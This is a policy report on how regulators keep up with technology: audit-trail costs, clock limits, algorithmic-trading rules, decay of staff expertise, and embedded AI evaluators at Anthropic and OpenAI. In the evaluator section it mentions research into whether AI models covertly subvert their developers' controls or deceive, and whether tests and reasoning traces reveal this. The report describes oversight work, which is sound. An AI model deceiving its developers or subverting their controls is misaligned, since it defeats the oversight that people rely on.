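When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that running the system would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said the costs "ballooned beyond belief". After cuts, the 2026 budget was still about $156 million.

Much of the cost increase came from growth in market activity. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC calculated that the number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, which means it doubled about every 20 months. The 2016 cost estimate works out to about $3.80 per million expected records, and the 2025 budget to about $1.60 per million records received in 2024. On that rough comparison, the cost per record fell while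 the total cost more than quadrupled. Critics can still fairly ask whether regulators need every record, because storing and processing quotes costs money even if nobody looks at them.

The exchanges and brokers who paid for the system fought over its cost. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding plan after a challenge by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group. The court put its ruling on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). That September, the SEC relaxed some of the system's requirements to save money. A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the system.

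Privacy was the other main complaint. The American Securities Association, a trade group, calls the database a "honeypot" that exposes investors to hackers and to government surveillance without a warrant. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers and dates of birth, and in February 2025 it let them stop collecting Americans' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held.

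Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers, because the system gives each customer a code. To identify the customer, they have to ask the brokers, often through the electronic version of the blue sheets, which dates from the late 1980s. This seems a reasonable compromise, because most surveillance looks for suspicious patterns and a regulator needs a name only after finding one. But it brings back some of the waiting that the audit trail was supposed to end.

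On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the system itself. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or to a body it chose, and Congress would fund the system. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the saving at more than $100 million a year. Most of that saving had probably been made already, since the system's budget fell by about $92 million between 2025 and 2026.

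Supporters argue that the exchanges had too little reason to control costs they could pass on to others. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers, blames "insular decision making" and overruns on the present arrangement. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq and Cboe also support congressional funding for the system. All of these supporters would benefit from no longer paying for it, but that doesn't make them wrong.

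Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also wants the SEC to run the audit trail but worries about funding. In its proposal, the SEC concedes that the system might have to compete with other programmes for money if Congress provides too little, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). The group's director of securities policy, Benjamin Schiffrin, calls the audit trail the SEC's most important tool against crime on Wall Street. Firms have until the next morning to report, so he overstates when he says that it lets the SEC watch the whole market in real time.

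The funding objection is serious because the volume of data has grown so fast. An industry fee can rise with trading, while Congress would have to approve enough money each year to keep up. The proposal would offset the appropriation with user fees, but that protects taxpayers more than it protects the system. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and Atkins expects the transition to last until late 2027, according to FTF News.

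### Clocks that may be wrong by 50 milliseconds

Regulators depend on the times firms record to put events at different firms in order. Under the audit trail's plan, a broker's clock may differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds, or by one second if the firm uses the clock only for orders handled by hand. The November proposal would keep both limits.

Fifty milliseconds is 50,000 microseconds, which is 5,000 to 10,000 times the winning margin in the most common London race. Two brokers' clocks can also be wrong in opposite directions, so they may differ by as much as 100 milliseconds. If one firm's records show an order at exactly 10:00:00 and another's show one 60 milliseconds later, the second order may have come first even if both firms are obeying the rule.

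The London researchers avoided this problem because one clock stamped every message as it reached the exchange. If that clock ran slightly slow, the recorded times would be wrong but the order would still be right. Aquilina and colleagues think other researchers could repeat their method with the times recorded by an exchange's own matching computer, if those times are precise enough and the failed messages are included. A regulator could therefore study races within one American exchange even if the brokers' clocks were inaccurate. It could not use this method for races across several of the country's trading venues, which the researchers counted in 2021 as 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues.

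Tighter clock standards help with some of this. The audit trail's plan requires exchanges to keep their own clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, and since January 2018 the European Union has required the same of firms that use high-frequency techniques. That limit is 500 times stricter than the American one for brokers, but it is still 10 to 20 times the most common winning margin, so timestamps that meet it cannot show who was first in a typical race between two venues.

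A signal takes about four milliseconds to travel from the futures exchange near Chicago to the share exchanges in New Jersey. An investigator can therefore tell whether a trader in New Jersey could have been reacting to a particular price change in Chicago if the clocks are accurate to 100 microseconds, but not if they may be 50 milliseconds out.

Timestamps accurate to within 50 milliseconds are good enough for most of what the SEC does. The steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted five minutes, which is 6,000 times as long. Spoofers, who place large orders to mislead other traders and then cancel them, often do so over seconds and repeat it many times. Insider trading cases usually depend on the day or hour of a trade. The audit trail also links the stages of each order, so investigators know that an order left the broker before it reached the exchange, even if the two clocks show otherwise.

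The limit has therefore become obsolete for one purpose but still serves others. Tightening it for every broker would impose a cost on many firms that never take part in a race. The European approach, which sets the strictest limit for the fastest traders, looks better suited to a market where a few firms do most of the racing.

### Three ways to write rules for trading machines

Regulators can also try to prevent accidents so that they have fewer to reconstruct. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they go out. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appear to be mistakes. The broker sets the limits, and the rule does not specify a technology.

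A trading failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, tested the rule on 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to begin complying. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched it back on. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million unwanted trades and lost over $460 million.

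The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, because the firm had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in, and had not connected its capital limits to anything that could stop an order. Compliance would probably have prevented most of the loss, so the accident does not show that the rule was obsolete. Human supervision also failed, as Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened and nobody acted on them. In October 2013 the firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

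A limit on how much a firm can put at risk goes out of date slowly, because it works the same way whether orders take a second or a microsecond to send. A rule that relied on staff to notice the problem would have gone out of date much sooner, because even a short delay is expensive when a firm is losing about $170,000 a second, as Knight was.

The CFTC first proposed a far more detailed rule, Regulation AT, in November 2015. It would have made some trading firms register for the first time, set standards for how firms developed and tested their software, and required firms to keep their source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Traders regard that code as their most valuable secret, and they objected fiercely. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it adopted three general principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to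 prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put electronic orders through risk checks, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

The principles let exchanges decide which checks are adequate and change those checks as trading changes. The CFTC therefore has less text to keep up to date, but it needs staff who can judge whether an exchange's choices are good enough. The detailed version might well have become outdated, but it never took effect, so the more than four and a half years the CFTC spent on it protected nobody.

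The European Union's detailed standards for algorithmic trading have applied since January 2018. Firms must test an algorithm before they use it, limit the price, value and volume of orders, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. They must also assess their own systems every year. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, which a large firm can survive if somebody acts on the alert.

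Detailed standards haven't prevented every accident either. Britain kept the EU's standards after Brexit, but on 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss the on-screen warnings. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. As with Knight, they blamed the firm's controls, and stricter rules would not necessarily have made those controls work.

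Nobody seems to have compared the results of the three designs. Two prominent failures are not enough for a comparison, because the orders that limits block are rarely reported. The cases do suggest that automatic limits matter more than the amount of detail in the rules around them, and that supervisors need to check whether the limits are connected and set low enough to bind.

The EU's detailed rules also need interpreting as trading methods change. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a briefing that extends the standards to trading systems that use AI. Supervisors can use the briefing without waiting for new legislation, but it is not binding. Some of the standards need little reinterpretation. A limit on order size, for example, works however a machine decided on the order. The testing requirement is harder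 to apply, because a test before launch is informative only if the algorithm keeps behaving as it did in the test, and a system that keeps learning from the market may start to behave differently.

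## How regulators' staff lose current expertise and how it is renewed

A supervisor can't judge whether a firm has properly tested a trading system that keeps learning unless they know how such systems behave today. Regulators lose this knowledge when staff leave and when the knowledge of those who stay goes out of date. Both are forms of expertise decay, but only departures appear in personnel records, so an agency can have every post filled and still lack the knowledge to judge the technology it regulates.

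### A model of staff knowledge

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real agency. Each year the agency hires h people, all with current knowledge. A share q of the existing staff quits, and of the up-to-date people who stay, a share δ falls behind. Headcount settles where new hires exactly replace the people who quit:

headcount = h/q

Someone who is up to date this year will still be there and up to date next year with probability (1 − q)(1 − δ). The number of up-to-date staff, E, therefore settles where E = h + (1 − q)(1 − δ)E, which gives

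E = h/(1 − (1 − q)(1 − δ))

An agency might hire ten people a year and lose 10% of its staff a year (q = 0.1), while 20% of its up-to-date staff fall behind the technology each year (δ = 0.2). It would then have 100 staff, about 36 of them up to date. If the technology speeds up and δ rises to 0.4, the agency still has 100 staff, but only about 22 are up to date.

| Case | Headcount | Staff with current knowledge |
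|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 36 |
| Knowledge ages twice as fast (δ = 0.4) | 100 | 22 |
| Half as many quit, and hiring stays at ten a year | 200 | 42 |
| Half as many quit, and the agency hires five a year to stay at 100 posts | 100 | 21 |
| The agency retrains a quarter of its out-of-date staff each year | 100 | 64 |

In the fourth case, the agency's staff stay longer but collectively know less, because there are fewer vacancies to fill with newcomers. Real agencies would do better, since people also learn on the job. The model also leaves out the value of experience. An examiner with 15 years' practice may know where firms tend to hide problems, and that knowledge can outlast several generations of software. But most agencies have a fixed number of posts, so persuading people to stay will not keep an agency current unless they also keep learning.

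Retraining about eight people a year has the largest effect in the table. Each retrained person adds as much current knowledge as a new recruit without needing a new post. If retraining takes three months per person, the agency loses about two person-years of work annually. The main difficulty is finding training that brings people up to date, and there seems to be little evidence on how well regulators' courses do this.

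In the model, a hiring freeze also reduces an agency's current knowledge by more than it reduces headcount. After a year without recruits, the agency in the starting case has lost 10 per cent of its staff but 28 per cent of its current knowledge, because some people have left without being replaced and others have stayed but fallen behind. Three years after normal hiring resumes, it is still almost four up-to-date people short.

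### How fast technical skills age

No study seems to have measured δ for regulators. The nearest evidence is research on how graduates' pay changes when employers start asking for different skills. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared about 22.7 million online job ads from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either had not existed in 2007 or had become 20 times as frequent. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had since vanished or become no more than a fifth as frequent. To avoid mistaking a change in the mix of employers for a change in the work, they compared similar jobs at the same employer in the same city.

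Skills changed fastest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The share of STEM job advertisements that listed machine learning or artificial intelligence skills rose from 3.9 per cent to 20.4 per cent. Graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrank quickly. An earlier version of the work, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), put the fall at more than half within the first ten years of working life.

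Deming and Noray argue that workers normally earn more with experience because they get better at the same tasks. In a fast-changing job the tasks keep changing, so workers have to learn new ones more often and gain less from each year of experience. Many leave such jobs. People who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in STEM at 24, but no more likely by 40. Deming and Noray argue that able people gain more from careers in which their learning accumulates. If the same is true inside regulators, an agency could lose its best technical staff to management even if none of them resigns.

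A pay advantage that halves in ten years falls by about 7 per cent a year. Using that as δ in the model would leave about 62 of the 100 staff up to date, rather than 36. But pay is a poor proxy for what a regulator knows. The advantage can shrink because other graduates catch up, even if the engineers have forgotten nothing. An examiner's technical knowledge could also age faster than a software engineer's, because the engineer has to learn new tools to do the job, whereas the examiner may only read about them. An examiner's knowledge of the law and of how to question a firm probably ages more slowly. The advertisements stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the rate for AI specialists is likely to be higher now.

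### Staff numbers

American regulators lost staff unusually fast in 2025, when the new administration cut the federal workforce. SEC chairman Paul Atkins told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had about 4,200 employees, compared with about 5,000 a year earlier. The CFTC's inspector general reported that the agency went from about 700 full-time posts to about 550 in the year to September 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, had well over 3,000 staff at the start of 2025. By the end of May it had about 2,500, according to the Department of Homeland Security's plan for a government shutdown.

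None of these figures counts people with current technical knowledge separately. If the departures were random, the CFTC lost about a fifth of its current expertise along with a fifth of its staff. But people with up-to-date skills usually have the best offers elsewhere. If 20 people left the agency in the model and 12 of them were among the 36 with current knowledge, it would lose a third of its current expertise. The SEC's loss of staff also matters for its proposal to run the audit trail itself, because a system that large needs engineers to supervise it even if a contractor does the daily work.

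Public bodies in Europe have been hiring staff to work on AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators. Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. It tests advanced models for the government but cannot order a company to do anything, so in Britain many of the people who understand the models best work outside any regulator.

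### Pay, fixed terms and borrowed experts

Higher pay is the most obvious remedy. The SEC has been able to pay more than the normal federal scale since 2002, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. A supplement of £50,000 for each of 100 specialists would cost £5 million a year before pensions and taxes, less than a tenth of what British regulators fined Citigroup over one mistaken order. That looks small compared with the harm a skilled supervisor might prevent. But better pay can't protect staff from a decision to shrink the agency, as happened in 2025 when the SEC offered eligible employees $50,000 to resign or retire.

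Pay scales also tend to fall behind when an agency most needs to keep its staff. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, traced the careers of American banking regulators through their published CVs. More of them left for the private sector when banks were doing well, and over the decades regulators' stints in government grew shorter, especially among the more educated. A salary an agency sets in an ordinary year may be far too low during a boom, when firms are also trying the most new things.

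An agency can also take the opposite approach, appointing people for fixed terms and accepting that they will leave. Suppose it fills its 100 posts with people on four-year terms, 25 of whom start each year, and nobody quits early. With δ = 0.2, about 74 of the 100 would be up to date, twice as many as in the starting case. With δ = 0.4, about 54 would be. But the agency would have to recruit 25 people a year instead of ten, and the average employee would have been there for about two years. The rules in GAO's 2009 sample took an average of just over four years to write, so even someone who started work on a typical rule on their first day would leave before it was final. Fixed terms therefore suit testing and technical advice better than rulemaking or long investigations.

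Secondment brings in people who keep their old jobs and will return to them. American agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits for two years, extendable to four. This fills a gap quickly, but the agency loses the knowledge when the secondee leaves. Secondees from a regulated company would know more about current practice, but would also have more reason to protect their employer. An agency can limit that conflict by keeping them off their employer's cases. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so in AI this could exclude secondees from much of the work they came to do.

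Outside panels cost less than permanent staff. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, and the Commission has capped it at 60 members. The members stay current because they do research for a living. However, they must be independent of AI providers, which rules out the people who work on unreleased models every day. The agency also still needs staff who know what to ask the panel and can tell whether its answers make sense.

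### The revolving door

All these remedies move people between regulators and the industries they regulate, which raises the fear of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests. An official who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it, and a former official who now works there may persuade old colleagues to do the same.

There is also a good argument that the prospect of a private job makes SEC lawyers tougher. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win such cases, and the best way for an SEC lawyer to prove that is to win some. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested whether this prospect made enforcement tougher or more lenient, using data on 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, it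 was associated with tougher enforcement, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

Lucca and colleagues also found little support for the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for later jobs at banks. More people left banking regulators for the private sector during periods of intense enforcement, whereas such a trade would predict fewer departures. Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules, which would still give officials a reason to keep the rules complicated. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators, which also suggests that the firms hired them for their expertise.

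These findings make a general ban on movement between regulators and industry look unwise, since it would deter the applicants with the most current knowledge. They are less reassuring about AI. Researchers can study the cases an agency brought much more easily than the ones it quietly dropped. A government AI specialist may also have only a handful of likely employers and may have tested models from all of them, whereas an SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, few of which he or she has ever regulated. A waiting period is a more limited safeguard than a ban. In the United States, a senior bank examiner cannot work for a bank he or she has recently examined until a year after leaving government. A similar rule for AI would hurt recruitment more, because a specialist's knowledge becomes noticeably dated after a year away from the newest models.

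### AI tools for supervisors

Regulators also hope software will let fewer staff monitor more activity. Britain's FCA regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise around 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort the information firms send in. Its chief executive, Rathi, has said it is also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that other agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

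Nobody could read a billion rows a day, so some automation is unavoidable, but the people who check the results can still become the bottleneck. If a tool flagged one row in a million, it would produce 1,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 44 people. An AI agent could dismiss most of the alerts first, which is presumably why a first responder is attractive. Staff would then have to check a sample of the dismissed alerts to learn what the agent was missing.

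AI tools help regulators much more with seeing what firms do than with judging it. A system trained on past cases of market abuse may miss a new kind, just as the risk scores that Baldwin and Black studied favoured familiar dangers. Staff who no longer do the first review may also lose the practice that taught them what abuse looks like. The FCA is still exploring the use of AI agents for this review and has yet to show that they catch more abuse or catch it sooner.

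### Examiners who work inside banks

Another way to keep staff current is to station them at the companies they regulate. At the largest American banks, teams of government examiners work on the premises for much of the year. They see internal reports as managers produce them and can talk to employees, so they learn about new products long before an annual inspection would uncover them. They can legally examine all of a bank's affairs, and their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers.

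The arrangement's known weakness is that examiners can come to see things the bank's way. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found examiners who deferred too much to the banks and a culture in which staff were reluctant to speak up. Agencies can rotate examiners between banks to reduce this risk, but they lose some knowledge of a bank each time an examiner leaves it.

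Close supervision can also fail even when examiners see the problem. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had identified many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing bank supervisors as a precedent. He said Anthropic would do so at once. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety,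 because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so outsiders should see that information and report their conclusions.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

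By then METR had almost finished its first large assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment required about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. At that rate, 20 government specialists could complete more than 30 such studies a year if they did nothing else. A modest agency could manage this if it can hire people with METR's skills and companies let them in.

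METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. They could still share their main conclusions freely, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, but the redactions leave readers with little means of narrowing METR's range themselves, so the public has to take much of the assessment on trust.

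METR has nonetheless disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff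 in advance and decides on any request for more access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most serious of these limits. A company's newest models are usually internal at first, so the public will learn about them only after release, if at all.

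Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

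That condition removes some of the value of being on site, because an outside tester would miss conversations with worried engineers. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

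Even so, Transluce's terms with OpenAI are better than those outside testers had a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company required outside testers to submit their publications for approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now controls its own text and can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions have significantly affected its conclusions.

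### Why these evaluators are not regulators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

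METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold suggests that it is more independent than Gyges feared. His point about authority is harder to answer, as a comparison with bank examiners makes clear:

| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Company's commitment | Agreement with the company |
| Who decides on redactions | Government | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI may request them |
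| What the public sees | Formal orders, but not examination reports | Findings, minus redactions | Findings on released models, minus redactions |
| What they can do if the company ignores them | Their agency can issue orders, fine it or remove managers | Publish | Publish, or appeal to a board committee |

Bank examiners publish less than METR does. They have less need to, because their agency can force a bank to act without announcing it. An embedded evaluator's only sanction is publicity, so redactions weaken it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written from the evaluators' side, similarly warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over real decisions.

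Embedding partly solves the problem of expertise, because people who work with unreleased models every day are unlikely to fall behind. But access alone does not make someone a good evaluator. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need skills suited to the particular system, EconoTimes reports. For example, someone who tests only the model may miss what it can do when other software lets it act as an agent.

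The knowledge also stays with private organisations. Transluce's complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its agreement mentions no government recipient. A regulator could gain much more from these programmes if it received the unredacted reports, or if its staff took turns working on the teams and brought back what they learned. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

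## Rules that update automatically

In the United States, updating a rule through ordinary rulemaking can take years, even when the regulator's staff know the rule is out of date. An automatic update mechanism avoids some of that delay. Legislators or officials decide in advance how a rule will change, or when someone must reconsider it, so nobody has to pass a new law each time.

How automatic a mechanism is depends on what happens if the regulator makes no new decision. The rule's content may change anyway, the rule may lapse, or officials may have to hold a review that could leave it as it was. The table runs from the most automatic mechanism to the least:

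| Mechanism | What happens without a new decision by the regulator | Who controls the update | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula tied to data | The number changes | Whoever calculates it | Bad data, or a formula that no longer fits |
| Outside standard "as amended" | The new edition becomes binding | The standards body | The body is slow, or serves its members |
| Change plan approved in advance | The product may change within set limits | The manufacturer | The plan does not cover the change that matters |
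| Expiry clause | The rule lapses | Whoever can renew it | Routine renewal, or an accidental lapse |
| Scheduled review | Officials must reconsider the rule | The agency | The review is late or has no effect |
| Power to amend an annex | Nothing | The agency | The agency does not use the power |

### Formulas tied to data

A 2015 law requires US federal agencies to adjust most of their maximum civil fines every January in line with consumer prices, so nobody has to argue each year that inflation has made them too small. But the formula uses the price index for the previous October, and in 2025 a government shutdown stopped officials from collecting that month's prices.

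American stock markets use a much faster formula. After the crash of May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA wrote a plan called "limit up-limit down" to prevent trades at wildly wrong prices. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The website of the LULD Plan explains that two data processors calculate an upper and a lower limit for each share throughout the trading day. They start from a reference price, which is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes:

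price limits = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

Shares above $3 can trade within 5 per cent of their reference price if the company is in one of two main indices, and within 10 per cent for most others. A share with the 5 per cent limit and a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the five-minute average price rises to $25.20, the limits stay the same, because a new reference price must differ from the old one by at least 1 per cent. If the average rises to $26, the limits become $24.70 and $27.30. The processors can update the limits every 30 seconds. If the market stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes.

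The calculation itself can go wrong. The Stack reported that on 3 June 2024 one processor had a problem with its price limits for almost an hour, possibly because of new software. Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke reported in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (2024) that the New York Stock Exchange wrongly halted about 40 stocks that morning. The processor switched to a second data centre that was still running the old software.

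A formula can also operate as written in conditions its designers did not anticipate. On the morning of 24 August 2015, prices of exchange-traded funds plunged while many of the shares they held had not yet started trading. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three halts per product.

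The percentages do not update automatically. In October 2023 the exchanges asked the SEC to apply the narrower limits to nearly all exchange-traded products. They had studied trades that narrower limits would have blocked and found that in most cases the price moved back within ten minutes, which suggested that investors had got a bad deal. The SEC refused almost 11 months later (Federal Register, 2024). It objected that a few heavily traded funds, which multiply the gains and losses of what they track, dominated the exchanges' statistics, so the results revealed little about nearly 2,000 thinly traded products.

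The SEC had raised this problem when it first published the proposal, so the refusal seems fair. But the exchanges had the burden of proof, so the gap in their evidence kept the old percentages in force whether or not those were right.

### Adopting an outside standard

A rule can require people to follow a private standard "as amended", so that each new edition becomes binding when the standards body publishes it. How current the rule stays then depends on how well that body keeps the standard up to date.

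American federal agencies generally cannot write regulations that automatically adopt new editions of an outside standard. The Office of the Federal Register must approve each reference to an outside document, and it limits the approval to a particular edition. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the FDA's new quality rules for device makers, which took effect in February 2026, incorporate the 2016 edition of an international standard, ISO 13485. If the standards body publishes another edition, the 2016 edition will remain the legal requirement until the FDA amends its rule. Even the FDA's default recognition of breakpoints applies to named editions.

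OSHA's regulations still cite some private standards from the 1960s. The agency does not penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. Employers can therefore adopt newer practices before OSHA updates its rules, although a cautious employer may still prefer to obey the rule as written.

States have more freedom, but some state courts have struck down laws that adopted future editions of private codes. These courts usually reason that legislators cannot approve a text that nobody has written yet.

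### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to an authorised medical device usually has to apply to the FDA again. The median review took 162 days for machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. A developer could easily have a better model ready before the FDA finished reviewing the last one.

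In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a "predetermined change control plan" in their applications for medical devices. A manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA encourages the same kind of plan for bacterial testing machines.

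The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) describes the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test the change and what results the change must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. When a change is ready, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists it and that it passed the agreed tests by the agreed methods. If so, the manufacturer records the change in its own files and releases it. Otherwise the manufacturer will probably have to apply again.

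Fibresolve is an AI device that has changed in this way. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The version the FDA authorised in 2024 reads only chest scans, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 against the original in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Version 2 had to detect more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80 per cent of those without it. The researchers also had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure compared with the original.

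A test compared version 2 with the original on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected 44.6 per cent of the cases, and the original detected 41.0 per cent. Version 2 correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the other patients, compared with 86.6 per cent for the original. These differences amount to three more cases detected and three fewer false alarms, which could easily be due to chance. The update still passed because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1.

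The test was not very demanding, because the interval was so wide that a version that detected about five percentage points fewer cases than the original could also have passed. Comparing each update with the original at least stops a series of small losses from adding up. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how well either version reads scans from the newest machines.

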